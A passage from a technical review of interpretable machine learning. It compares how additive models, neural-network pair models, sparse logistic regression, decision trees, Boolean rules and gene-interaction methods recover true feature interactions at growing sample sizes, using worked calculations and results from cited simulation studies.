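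### GAMI-Net

*GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) fits the same kind of model with a small neural network for each main effect and each pair. It first fits all the main effects and removes those that contribute too little to accuracy on validation data. It then uses FAST to choose up to 20 pairs, fits them with the main effects frozen, and prunes them in the same way. Finally, it retrains everything that remains.

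Under a rule called weak heredity, a pair is a candidate only if at least one of its features has kept its main effect. If pruning leaves only the two drugs out of 100 features, the rule cuts the candidates from 4,950 pairs to 197. With 400 patients, the chance that the drug pair is among the top ten then rises from 49% to 86%. However, a small sample can hide a weak main effect, and pruning then removes the feature. If this happens to both features in a pair, their interaction is lost too. In an exclusive-or pattern, neither feature has a main effect, so the rule excludes the true pair unless one of them survives pruning by chance.

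The clarity penalty deals with the division between main effects and interactions. For a main effect h_j and a pair function f_jk, the penalty is

Ω = | (1/n) · Σ h_j(x_j)·f_jk(x_j, x_k) |

where the sum runs over the training examples. The algorithm multiplies the total of these penalties by a constant λ and adds it to the loss. In the running example, drug A's purified main effect is ±0.56. If half of it ended up in the pair function, the penalty would be 0.28², or 0.078, and if the pair function held only the exclusive-or pattern, the penalty would be zero. It would also be zero if the pair function held the whole main effect and h_j were flat, so the method relies on fitting the main effects first as well.

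Yang and colleagues tested the method on a numeric outcome generated from six features, with 94 irrelevant features added. With 10,000 examples and uniformly distributed features, GAMI-Net kept exactly the six true main effects and the two true pairs. An EBM set to include 20 pairs kept all 100 main effects, and at least 18 of its pairs were false. The true terms made up only about 80% of the EBM's total importance. Removing the heredity rule made little difference to accuracy, but all six features had main effects in this test, so the rule could not have excluded a true pair.

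### Sparse logistic regression

A logistic model can find an interaction only if the analyst supplies its product term. To cover every pair of 100 features, the analyst adds 4,950 product columns and fits the model with the lasso, which usually keeps some false terms if its penalty is tuned for prediction.

How the features are coded affects which false terms enter. With features coded 0 and 1, drug A's column has a correlation of 0.58 with the product of drug A and an unrelated feature that is equally often 0 and 1. The lasso shrinks drug A's coefficient, which leaves part of the drug's effect in the residuals, and the product can stand in for that part. If the software standardises the columns, this leftover effect alone brings each such product 58% of the way to the lasso's threshold for admission, so a moderate chance pattern in the data is enough to admit it. With balanced features coded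 −1 and +1, the correlation is zero and this source of false products disappears.

A product of two numeric features can also represent only one shape of interaction, in which the effect of one feature changes in a straight line as the other increases. The middle-half pattern described above has no correlation with such a product, so a logistic model would miss it at any sample size. An analyst can add columns to represent other shapes, but each is another candidate that may enter the model by chance.

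### Greedy and exhaustive decision trees

Most tree algorithms are greedy. They choose the single split that best separates the classes, then repeat this within each branch without revisiting earlier choices. In the running example, a split on drug A gives branches with risks of 40% and 65%, so a greedy algorithm can find the drugs.

The tree cannot do the same for the exclusive-or population described earlier, because splitting on either drug leaves a risk of 50% in both branches, so neither drug looks better than an irrelevant feature. With 100 yes/no features, the first split falls on one of the drugs only 2% of the time, however many patients there are. If the tree happens to split on one drug, the other becomes the obvious next choice. But even in a tree of depth six, with ample data, only about 10% of paths would split on either drug early enough to use both.

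An exhaustive search compares whole trees. The tree that splits on drug A and then on drug B in each branch has an accuracy of 80%, while every tree without both drugs has 50%. A sample of 100 patients is enough to show the difference, because the exclusive-or pattern for the two drugs is then about 6 standard errors from zero, while the strongest chance pattern among the other 4,949 pairs is typically about 3.8. However, exhaustive search has more ways to fit noise than this count of pairs suggests, because the two branches can split on different features, which gives about 980,000 arrangements at depth two.

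*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy trees with GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small tree, on 79 two-class data sets. The greedy trees were slightly more accurate. GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes but took about 100 times as long to train. Recent versions of GOSDT save time by using a black-box ensemble to guide the search, so they could miss whatever the ensemble missed.

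Both kinds of tree have less data for each split as they branch. With 400 patients in the running example, about 200 are on drug A. Among them, drug B raises the risk by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.7. If the data include 98 irrelevant features, the largest chance difference among them is typically about 18 points, so the next split will probably use an irrelevant feature instead of drug B. Nested splits are also weak evidence of an interaction, because the tree for "x1 or x2" is optimal whether or not x1 and x2 interact.

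### Boolean rules

A Boolean rule can express any pattern of labels if it is long enough, so the limit on its length determines which interactions it can include. *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions* (2024) describes a search that finds the most accurate formula of each length on training data and stops when longer formulas begin to overfit. The number of formulas grows exponentially with length, and on most real data sets overfitting appeared early. *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (2023) reports final formulas of lengths 6, 8 and 7 for its three data sets.

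If a formula's length is the total number of times that features, "and", "or" and "not" appear in it, the rule "x1 or x2" has length 3. The shortest formula for exclusive-or, "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)", has length 8. A search limited to length 7 because the sample is small cannot return that formula.

In *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024) limit the number of features instead. Their method splits each numeric feature at its median, selects up to ten features, and gives each combination of values its majority label. It then keeps the smallest set of features whose validation accuracy is within one percentage point of the best. The labelling step handles exclusive-or easily, but the selection step scores features one at a time, so its scores don't favour two features that matter only together.

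They also prove how many examples make the learned rule match the optimal classifier for the selected features. If the positive and negative shares of the population differ by at least ε in every combination of k features, the two match with probability at least 1 − δ when

n ≥ 2·ln(2^(k+1)/δ)/ε²

In the running example, the single-drug groups set ε at 0.05, and the bound requires 4,060 patients for 95% confidence. The calculation in the previous section shows that about 400 are enough, so the bound overestimates the required sample size about tenfold.

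A second bound covers rules that may mislabel some combinations but have an error within ε of the optimum:

n ≥ 2^(2k+1)·ln(2^(k+1)/δ)/ε²

For three features, a tolerance ε of 5 percentage points and 99% confidence, Jaakkola and colleagues give a sample size of 18,887. However, they divided by ε instead of ε², and the formula actually gives about 378,000. Only one of their twelve data sets is that large.

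Their smallest data set has 63 tissue samples and 5,997 yes/no features derived from genes. Most runs returned a rule of the form "p1 or p2", with an average accuracy of 80.6%. The agreement between runs is weak evidence for those two genes, because each run left out just one sample and there were about 18 million pairs to choose from.

A rule can also appear to contain more interactions than the data require. For heart disease, two of the ten runs gave "(p1 and p2) or (p1 and not p3) or (p2 and not p3)". This is true when at least two of three warning signs are present, so an additive score with one point per sign gives the same labels. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) show in *Interpretable DNFs* that rules and trees differ in how compactly they express such patterns. A rule can express a majority vote of 2k − 1 features using terms of k features, but a tree needs a depth of 2k − 1.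 Parity requires long terms in a rule and a deep tree, because every explanation of a prediction has to include all the features.

### An interaction with no main effects

FAST examines pairs of features directly, so it can find a two-feature exclusive-or that a greedy tree misses. In an exclusive-or of three or more features, no single feature or pair shows any pattern. In *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks*, Guo and Barbu (2020) tested whether small neural networks could learn such interactions from limited data.

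They drew features uniformly between −1 and 1 and labelled a case positive when the product of the first three, four or five was above zero. The labels had no noise. The networks had one hidden layer, and the test set had 3,000 cases. In one comparison, the networks received either the relevant features alone or 15 features, of which 10 to 12 were irrelevant. Test AUC rose with the number of training examples, but with irrelevant features it never reached the level of networks trained without them.

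Across 100 random starts on the same data, the training loss and test AUC varied widely. With 3,000 examples and 20 hidden units, Guo and Barbu counted how many starts it took on average to reach a training AUC of 0.95. The number grew faster than exponentially as they added irrelevant features, and they concluded that training would be impractical with hundreds of such features. Larger networks eventually reached a training AUC of 1, but their test AUC stopped improving.

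As with the parities in the previous section, a shortage of information cannot explain these failures. A program that checked all 3,003 possible sets of five among the 15 features against noise-free labels would identify the right set from 16 examples more than 95% of the time.

Guo and Barbu's remedy was to start with 1,024 hidden units, prune them to 128 during training, and then remove the features with the smallest weights. With 15 features, this usually gave a higher test AUC than training an ordinary network on the relevant features alone. But the procedure was given the number of features to keep, which an analyst would not normally know.

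### Small and large model classes

A small model class leaves less room for chance patterns but may not contain the truth. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, express this as a sum of two errors:

error of the learned model = lowest error in the class + estimation error

Restricting the class of rules can only raise the approximation error, but it usually lowers the estimation error. For a learner that minimises training error, the estimation error is at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and the confidence level. Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For 100 yes/no features, d is 101 for additive rules and 5,051 once all pairwise products are included, so the larger class needs about 50 times as many examples for the same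 guarantee.

In a logistic model, each estimated coefficient adds roughly 1/(2n) nats to the expected log loss on new cases, where n is the number of training patients. In the running example, including the product term reduces the loss by 0.012 nats, so it improves predictions once there are more than about 42 patients. If an analyst instead fits all 4,950 products of 100 features without a penalty, and only one is real, the break-even point is about 206,000 patients. Most of the methods above are meant to bring the requirement closer to 42 patients by discarding candidate products early, but they risk discarding the real one.

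Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that an interpretable class can be more or less accurate than a larger one. When there are far more training examples than the larger class's VC dimension, restricting the choice to the interpretable class brings little benefit, and it lowers accuracy if that class omits something important. With fewer examples, the restriction may improve accuracy. But they measure only classification error, so their analysis would favour the additive class in the running example.

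Small classes can also be hard to search. Learning a rule made of three "and" clauses joined by "or" requires a number of noise-free examples roughly proportional to the number of features, but no fast algorithm for finding such a rule is known or expected. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a fast alternative that rewrites the rule as one long conjunction, but its guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to the cube of the number of features.

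Large classes can also require more computation to explain. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study the smallest set of features that guarantees a neural network's prediction. In a purely additive network, the number of checks needed to find this set is proportional to the number of features. They prove that allowing interactions can make it exponential, even if each interaction involves only a fixed number of features. The problem remains manageable if the interactions are sparse and overlap little.

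### Accuracy and sample size on real data

Billa and colleagues provide the broadest recent evidence on how these methods perform at different sample sizes. They used 216 real data sets, testing nine methods on the 137 with numeric outcomes and seven on the 79 with two classes. Some methods, such as the EBM, were tested in both groups. They tuned each model separately for each data set.

For classification, there was no stable ranking of methods. The EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did poorly, but the other methods overlapped. Dividing the data sets into smaller and larger halves did not produce a consistent order either. A model trained to use a data set's size, number of features and other properties to predict which of two classifiers would perform better was rarely better than guessing the average difference.

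For numeric outcomes, the pattern was clearer. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, ranked high on small data sets but lower on large ones. Tripling its time limit on ten of the large data sets made almost no difference. Its formulas stayed short as the samples grew, and Billa and colleagues attribute its lower ranking to a selection rule that penalises complexity too heavily. This fits the trade-off described above, since a restriction that helps with few examples can hurt with many.

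The comparison does not measure interaction recovery, because the true interactions in these data sets are unknown. The settings also limited which interactions the models could include, since each EBM was allowed at most two pairwise interactions and the logistic models had no product terms. The small and large data sets come from different problems, so the results are not learning curves. The following table is therefore based on how each method searches for interactions and on the calculations and simulations above.

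| Learner | Interactions it can represent | Typical small-sample error |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model, or logistic model without products | None | Omits every interaction, as it would with any sample |
| Logistic model with products and a lasso penalty | The products supplied | Keeps false products and shrinks the true ones |
| Pairwise additive model with FAST | Any function of two features | Leaves the true pair out of the top K and fills the list with chance pairs |
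| GAMI-Net | Functions of two features, at least one of which has kept its main effect | Prunes weak main effects and loses their interactions |
| Greedy decision tree | Any combination within its depth | Splits on irrelevant features, and misses exclusive-or even with large samples |
| Exhaustive decision tree | Any combination within its size limit | Fits a chance combination that happens to beat the true one |
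| Boolean rule | Any pattern of labels within its length or feature limit, but not the size of an effect | Stops at a formula too short for the interaction, or drops features that matter only together |

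## Testing recovery at increasing sample sizes on data with known answers

The calculations so far treat one weakness of a learner at a time. A real learner has to estimate main effects, choose pairs and set its penalties on the same limited sample. No formula covers all of these steps at once, but a simulation can. The analyst defines a population with known interactions, trains the learner on larger and larger samples from it, and records how accuracy and explanation error change.

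### The procedure

1. Choose a generator, which is a rule that draws features and gives η(x) for each case. It should resemble the intended application in its number of features, their correlations and the share of positives, and it should not happen to suit one learner.
2. Calculate the truth. The optimal accuracy is the average of max(η(x), 1 − η(x)). With a few yes/no features, the analyst can average over every combination. Otherwise, a million random cases give the optimal accuracy with a standard error of at most 0.025 percentage points. The true main effects and interactions come from purifying the true log-odds.
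3. Draw one large training sample and cut nested sets from it, such as the first 100 cases, the first 200 and the first 400.
4. Train the learner on each set, using only that set to tune its settings.
5. Repeat with new training samples and, if the learner has random starting points, with several seeds for each sample.
6. Measure accuracy on a large, fixed test set, measure explanation error against the purified truth, and plot both against the number of examples.

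Nested training sets make the recovery curve smoother because each step adds cases to the same sample instead of replacing it. But an unlucky early draw then affects every later point, so one nested sequence is not enough.

Accuracy and explanation error have different units, so plotting them on one axis requires a common scale. One option is to express each as a percentage of its value for a model that has learned nothing. In the running example, such a model predicts the side effect for everyone and has no interaction. Its accuracy is 52.5%, 15 points below the optimum, and its interaction is off by 1.35. The table applies this scale to the classifier that uses the observed shares in the four groups.

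| Patients | Accuracy still missing | Average error of the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 52% |
| 200 | 5% | 37% |
| 400 | 1.5% | 26% |
| 800 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 1,600 | under 0.01% | 13% |

The analyst has to set a cutoff before determining where a curve levels out. With a cutoff of 10%, the accuracy curve levels out soon after 100 patients, but the interaction curve does so only at about 2,700. The height at which a curve flattens matters as much as the sample size. For example, an additive model would reach zero on the accuracy curve but stay at 100% on the interaction curve however large the sample.

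The number of repetitions limits how precisely we can estimate a learner's success rate. If a learner finds the right interactions in five runs out of five, its true success rate could be as low as 48% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). If it fails in all five, the rate could be as high as 52%. With 100 runs and a true rate of 80%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 4 percentage points.

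### Choosing the settings

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, published a convenient generator in September 2026. It has separate settings for the dependence between features and the strength of interactions. Eight normally distributed features each have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The log-odds of the positive class are

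f(x) = κ·(√(1 − τ)·A(x) + √τ·H(x))

A is a sum of one-feature functions, such as 1.2·x1 and 0.9·sin(1.5·x2), and H contains the interactions:

H(x) = x1·x2 + x3·x4 + 0.8·x5·x6

The program rescales A and H to a variance of one and chooses κ so that f has a standard deviation of 2.5. It then draws each label with probability η(x). When the features are independent, A and H are uncorrelated, and τ is exactly the share of the variance in the log-odds that comes from interactions.

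Selbæk and Hammer used the generator to test explanation methods by rebuilding a model's predictions from its explanation. They varied τ from 0 to 0.75 with ρ at zero, and ρ from 0.30 to 0.85 with τ at 0.20. Every data set had 2,000 cases, so their results contain no learning curve. Drawing nested samples from the same generator would produce one.

**Interaction strength.** With independent features, the coefficient of x1·x2 is 0.49 when τ is 0.10 and 1.33 when τ is 0.75. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the coefficient, so the weaker setting should need about 7.5 times as many examples. The optimal accuracy stays at roughly 80% because f always has the same standard deviation. If the generator only enlarged the interactions, the classes would also become easier to separate, and the analyst could not tell which change had improved recovery.

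**Feature dependence.** When x1 and x2 are correlated, their product partly follows x1² and x2², which are main effects. For normally distributed features, the share of the product's variance that no sum of functions of x1 and x2 can reproduce is

((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))²

| Correlation ρ | Share of x1·x2 that is pure interaction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.60 | 22% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% |

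When features are dependent, τ therefore no longer equals the share of interactions. Raising ρ also weakens the interactions, so an analyst should purify the true log-odds again at each value of ρ before scoring a model.

**Label noise.** Drawing labels from η(x) already makes some of them unpredictable. If f were normally distributed, halving its standard deviation to 1.25 would lower the optimal accuracy from about 81% to 71%. Some simulations add noise by flipping a fixed share of labels, but this changes the true explanation. In the running example, flipping 10% of labels moves the class probabilities to 0.26, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.66. The interaction shrinks from −1.35 to −1.03, and the sample needed for 80% power rises from 330 patients to 530. Flipping can also create an interaction. If the probability for patients on both drugs were 0.9, the log-odds would be additive before flipping but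 have an interaction of −0.18 afterwards. The analyst has to calculate the true explanation from the probabilities after flipping, or a learner that fits the data correctly will appear to be wrong.

**Irrelevant features.** Eight features form 28 pairs, three of which interact in this generator. Adding 92 independent features with no effect would raise the number of pairs to 4,950 and test the learner's search much harder. Hu and colleagues distinguish irrelevant features, which are independent of everything that affects the outcome, from redundant features, which have no effect of their own but correlate with features that do. Their generator has ten of each, along with ten features that affect the outcome.

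### A classification curve with a known optimum

*Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (Chubarian, Joyce and Turán, 2025) plots accuracy and interaction recovery together for an explainable boosting machine. The data come from a Bayesian network, which draws the class first and then each feature, with probabilities that depend on the class and at most one other feature. Each link between two features adds a product term to the log-odds, so the links are the true interactions. The network has 14 yes/no features and 12 links. Because there are only 16,384 possible inputs, the optimal accuracy can be calculated exactly, and it is 92.66%.

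Chubarian and colleagues trained on samples of up to 2,000 cases, in steps of five, with five-fold cross-validation. They set the algorithm to keep 12 pairs, a number an analyst would not normally know to choose. The share of true pairs among those 12 rose with the sample size and levelled off at about 70%. The table shows three of the models from samples of 1,600. Its last column gives the relative coefficient error, calculated from their published interaction coefficients.

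| Model | Accuracy | True pairs found | False pairs | Relative error of the interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal classifier | 92.66% | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 92.15% | 8 | 4 | 34% |
| B | 92.12% | 9 | 3 | 22% |
| C | 91.98% | 10 | 2 | 21% |

All three models are within 0.7 percentage points of the optimal accuracy, yet between a sixth and a third of their pairs are false. Model A is slightly more accurate than the other two but has the worst explanation. Interactions matter a great deal in this population, since the three models would be only about 76% accurate without their pair terms. A model could still miss some interactions and be nearly optimal, because the missing ones were weak.

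Eight true pairs appeared in all three models, always with the right sign. The other four had the smallest true coefficients. An analyst can use the published probabilities and the eight-count formula from the section on sample sizes to calculate how many examples each pair would need for 80% power if tested alone.

| True pair | Interaction (log-odds) | Models that found it | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
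| x3 and x7 | 1.55 | 3 of 3 | 240 |
| x10 and x14 | 0.95 | 1 of 3 | 800 |
| x8 and x9 | 0.62 | 0 of 3 | 1,800 |
| x10 and x13 | −0.54 | 1 of 3 | 3,000 |
| x1 and x3 | −0.24 | 1 of 3 | 17,000 |

A search over all 91 pairs would need more examples. The plateau near 70% is probably not a permanent limit. With 1,600 examples, the strong pairs were already easy to find and the weakest was almost impossible to find, so recovery was unlikely to rise much between 1,600 and 2,000. An analyst who stopped at 2,000 might conclude that more data would not help. A learning curve should extend past the sample size that the power calculation gives for the weakest interaction of interest, and a logarithmic axis makes the later rise easier to see.

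Only one model found the pair x1 and x3, and it gave the pair a coefficient of −0.86, more than three times its true size. Such overestimates can happen when only large estimates pass selection.

Some of the false pairs were closely related to the missing ones. Model A omitted the pair x1 and x3 but included x1 and x7, and x7 depends directly on x3 in the network. Chubarian and colleagues noticed several substitutions of this kind, in which a feature's grandparent or sibling in the network replaced its parent. A score that counts only exact matches gives no credit for these substitutions.

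The experiment uses only one small network, and Chubarian and colleagues describe it as a snapshot of ongoing work. The five cross-validation training sets share most of their cases, so results would vary more between independent samples than they do between these models. But the study compares a classifier's accuracy with a known optimum and its interactions with the true ones at many sample sizes, and few published experiments do both.

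### Ten times as many examples without better recovery

More data would probably have revealed the missing pairs in the Bayesian network, but in a separate experiment from 2022, more data did not reveal the pairs that were missed. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* tests the explainable boosting machine, GAMI-Net and GAMI-Tree on data sets of 50,000 and 500,000 cases, using half of each for training. GAMI-Tree searches for pairs with small curve-fitting trees and repeats the search after fitting the first set.

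One of its generators has eight pairwise interactions of various shapes among 30 features. When the features were uncorrelated, every method found all eight. The table gives the results for a correlation of 0.5 and a binary outcome.

| Method | Test AUC, 50,000 cases | Test AUC, 500,000 cases | True pairs missed at either size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.962 | 0.963 | 3 of 8 |
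| GAMI-Net | 0.964 | 0.963 | 3 of 8 |
| GAMI-Tree | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0 of 8 |

Each method could keep ten pairs, enough for all eight true ones. The two methods that missed pairs both use FAST to choose pairs in a single round. The formula above shows that at a correlation of 0.5, only 36% of the variance of a simple product is pure interaction. Surrogates of the stronger interactions, formed by correlated features, also outranked some of the weaker true pairs. A larger sample makes this ranking more precise but does not correct its errors. GAMI-Tree also missed one pair in its first round, but found it after fitting the others, because their surrogates no longer explained anything.

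The AUC values give almost no sign of the difference. With a numeric outcome, the same generator made the problem visible. Hu and colleagues reported average squared errors over ten random splits of the data, where noise alone contributes 0.25:

| Method | Error, 50,000 cases | Error, 500,000 cases | True pairs missed at either size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.413 | 0.355 | 2 of 8 |
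| GAMI-Net | 0.342 | 0.311 | 2 of 8 |
| GAMI-Tree | 0.275 | 0.260 | 0 of 8 |

Here, an analyst who saw the explainable boosting machine stall at 0.355 while another method reached 0.260 would know that something was missing, but probably could not tell from AUC values of 0.963 and 0.964.

More data did improve the estimated shapes of the interactions that the methods had found. In the classification data with 50,000 cases, the fitted interactions were noisy and too small, and one lacked a clear quadratic pattern that it should have shown. With 500,000 cases, they were closer to the truth, and GAMI-Tree's were the closest. The list of pairs had stopped improving on this problem while the shapes were still getting better, so tracking only one would have been misleading about the other.

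The comparison is useful because it shows that a selection error can persist even when the sample size increases tenfold. However, two sizes are too few to show where recovery levels out, and the smaller one is already larger than many real data sets. The comparison also does not give the optimal AUC.

### How often gene studies select the right genes

Geneticists have run simulations of this kind for much longer, because they often look for sets of genes that affect a disease mainly in combination. They usually measure power, the share of simulated data sets in which a method finds the true set. Many of these studies use multifactor dimensionality reduction (MDR), which works much like a search for the best short rule. Each gene variant has three possible values, so two variants give nine combinations. *A comparison of internal validation techniques for multifactor dimensionality reduction*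 (2010) explains that MDR labels a combination high-risk if its ratio of cases to controls exceeds a threshold, and low-risk otherwise. MDR repeats this for every set of variants and keeps the set whose labels are most accurate.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Practical and Theoretical Considerations in Study Design for Detecting Gene-Gene Interactions*, provide the most useful design, because they also calculate the highest accuracy that the true genes allow. They simulated ten variants, of which two, three or four affected the disease, in samples of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 people, half of them cases. They generated 200 data sets for each of 180 scenarios. They counted a result as a success only if the method selected exactly the true variants and its test accuracy was above the level that only 5% of shuffled data sets reached.

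The table gives the approximate sample size needed for at least 80% power with GMDR, a version of MDR that adjusts for another influence on the disease, such as age.

| True variants | Highest possible accuracy | People needed | Average number per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 60% | 500 | 56 |
| 2 | 56–62% | 1,000 | 111 |
| 3 | 56% | 2,000 | 74 |
| 4 | 56% | 4,000 | 49 |

Each extra variant triples the number of combinations, and it roughly doubled the required sample when accuracy stayed the same. Chen and colleagues recommend at least 4,000 people for interactions whose highest possible accuracy is below 56%. When MDR or GMDR chose a wrong set, that set usually included at least one true variant, so a measure that gave partial credit would have risen at smaller sample sizes than power did.

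In this work, accuracy and recovery improve over similar sample sizes. For a two-variant pattern with a highest possible accuracy of 64.8%, average test accuracy came close to that limit with 1,000 to 2,000 people. Accuracy and recovery improve together because the two-variant scenarios use a checkerboard pattern, which is related to exclusive-or and has very weak main effects. A wrong pair therefore predicts little better than chance, so a method that selects by accuracy tends to choose the right one. The running example has strong main effects, so selecting by accuracy doesn't favour the right pair in this way.

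When MDR selects two features, that also doesn't show that they interact. In the running example, it would select the two drugs and label the four groups the same way with or without the interaction. Its power measures how often it selects the right features, which is evidence about interactions only when the generator gives those features almost no separate effects.

The other gene studies vary conditions that Chen and colleagues held fixed. Yee, Kwon and colleagues (2013), in *A Modified Entropy-Based Approach for Identifying Gene-Gene Interactions in Case-Control Study*, crossed samples of 400, 1,000 and 2,000 people with 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 variants, only two of which mattered. This separates the effect of sample size from that of the number of irrelevant features. They generated 100 data sets per setting for each of eight genetic models, and counted a success whenever the true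 pair ranked first, even if it was not significant. Ranking pairs at random would sometimes succeed under this definition, with a chance of 1 in 45 for ten variants, so the study's power figures are not directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues. Their method, which ranks pairs by how much information they give about the disease, beat MDR in most settings.

In *Alternative contingency table measures improve the power and detection*, Bush, Edwards and colleagues (2008) kept MDR's labels but replaced classification error with other scores when choosing the best feature set. This improved detection on 40 genetic models. A learner can therefore recover interactions better from the same data if it does not select by accuracy.

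A larger sample helps most when the method already fits the problem. In *Risk score modeling of multiple gene to gene interactions* (2013), one interacting pair was hard to find, and increasing the sample from 300 to 400 raised MDR's power from 0.46 to 0.68. The study then mixed two different causal pairs in equal proportions. MDR keeps one best set, and doubling the sample from 400 to 800 did little for three of the four models:

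| Genetic model | MDR, 400 people | MDR, 800 people | Aggregated MDR, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The last column shows a version of that study's new method that combines many interactions into one risk score. Its power on model 3 was only 0.31 with 400 people, so it did benefit from the larger sample.

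More recent gene studies follow the same plan. *HiSSI* (2019) compared methods on 100 data sets per setting, each with 100 variants and a sample size of 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000. Every method's power rose substantially with sample size. In some settings, the data contained close correlates of the true variants but not the variants themselves, which resembles the problem of near-duplicate features.

These results are good evidence that recovery in classification can require thousands of examples even with only ten candidate features. They can't be used to determine how many a modern additive model or tree would need, because MDR checks every set of features, which avoids the errors of a quick search, and labels whole groups instead of estimating curves. Using equal numbers of cases and controls matters less, because it shifts all the log-odds by the same constant and leaves interactions on that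 scale unchanged, although it does change the optimal classifier.

### Recovery counts for a numeric outcome

The June 2026 study by Kuskova and colleagues provides the clearest recent counts, though for regression rather than classification. The outcome is a number that depends on four independent time series. Two of the series affect it directly, and each of the other two changes the size of one of those effects through a gate. A run succeeds if the model identifies the right gate variable for both effects. None of the five runs succeeded at 1,000 time steps, four succeeded at 5,000, and all five succeeded at both 25,000 and 100,000.

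The change between 1,000 and 5,000 is probably not due to chance, but the change from four successes to five could be. The model's estimates of the gates' shapes improved much more slowly than its identification of their variables. Over the whole range of sample sizes, one gate's error fell from 0.29 to 0.15 and the other's only from 0.31 to 0.27, and both then levelled off. Saying that the model "recovered the structure" from 25,000 steps would therefore be correct about the variable names but misleading about the size of their effects.

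The study also compared models of similar capacity, with five seeds at each of three sample sizes. The noise in the outcome sets a floor of 0.010 for the squared error.

| Model | Error, 25,000 steps | Error, 100,000 steps | Runs with the right structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.173 | 0.172 | cannot represent it |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.0114 | 0.0106 | shows no structure |
| Pairwise additive | 0.0115 | 0.0106 | 15 of 15 |
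| Model with gates | 0.0113 | 0.0106 | 12 of 15 |

At 25,000 steps the model with gates had the lowest error of the four, by a negligible margin, and a worse record of recovery than the pairwise additive model. The gap between 15 and 12 is weak evidence of a real difference, however. Even if the 30 runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. They were not independent, because the three failures came from the same seed, at 5,000, 25,000 and 100,000 steps. In effect, one starting point out of five failed, and it still failed with 20 times as much data. Kuskova and colleagues also had to score the two models differently, using the strength of the fitted interactions for the additive model and the top gate for the model with gates.

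The repeated failure shows why the procedure needs several seeds at every size. Someone who used only that seed would have seen failure at every size and blamed the method or the data. Too few seeds can also make a method look more reliable than it is. In the first set of runs, the same type of model succeeded in all ten runs at 25,000 and 100,000 steps, but in the matched comparison it failed in two of ten. Five runs per size are too few to distinguish a method that always works from one that fails for a fifth of its starting points.

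These sample sizes don't carry over to classifiers, because the outcome here is numeric and its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A classification version of the experiment would probably need more examples to recover the interactions equally well.

### A subsampling curve without a known truth

When the true interactions are unknown, an analyst can still train on growing portions of a real data set, but the resulting curve cannot show how well the model recovers those interactions. Dineen, Kridel and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, using US Census records to predict a two-class label from 14 features. They trained a neural network on samples of different sizes and ranked its features both by Shapley values and by how much its accuracy changed when they altered each feature. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two sets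 of importance scores, which is 1 when the scores are proportional.

| Records | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The similarity fell by almost a third before it rose. The table gives only one figure for each sample size, so it is unclear whether the dip is real or due to chance variation in one training run. Dineen and colleagues saw a general trend towards agreement but concluded they had too little evidence to link better performance to more similar explanations.

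Like the converging Shapley values that Poiret and colleagues found, even a smooth rise to 1 would not have shown that the explanations were correct. Both methods here describe the same fitted network, so if the network has learned a false pattern, both can accurately reflect it.

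## Whether more accurate models give better explanations

Several studies have found that more accurate models tend to have better explanations. This seems to conflict with the excess-error formula, under which a model can reach the optimal accuracy with an interaction of any size. But most of these studies compare models with very different accuracies, and they usually score only which features an explanation includes, not the interactions between them.

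### Artificial data with known rules

Some of the earliest evidence comes from Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009, *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*), who explained classifiers' predictions on artificial data and found that the better a classifier predicted, the closer its explanations came to the true rule. Robnik-Šikonja (2018, *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*) reports the same result for an earlier method that hides one feature at a time.

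The 2009 method retrains the classifier on every subset of the features and records how much each subset changes the prediction for a case, compared with using no features. The interaction of a set of features is the part of this change that its smaller subsets don't account for, and it is divided equally among the features in the set. In the running example, a model that predicts the true risks gives a patient on both drugs a risk of 52.5% with no features, 65% with one drug known and 70% with both known. Each drug alone adds 12.5 points and the two together add 17.5, so the interaction is −7.5 points and each drug's contribution is 8.75. The best additive model is equally accurate (67.5%), but it puts this patient's risk at 77.1%, which makes each drug's contribution 12.3 points.

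Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, describe the eight artificial data sets from the Ljubljana work, each with 2,000 cases and four to eight features. Three are variants of exclusive-or, two are disjunctions ("or" rules), one has independent features, one has clustered classes, and one has only irrelevant features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained several kinds of classifier on half of each data set, and the table gives some of the accuracies they report.

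| Data set | Classifier | Accuracy | Share of the largest class | What the classifier learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
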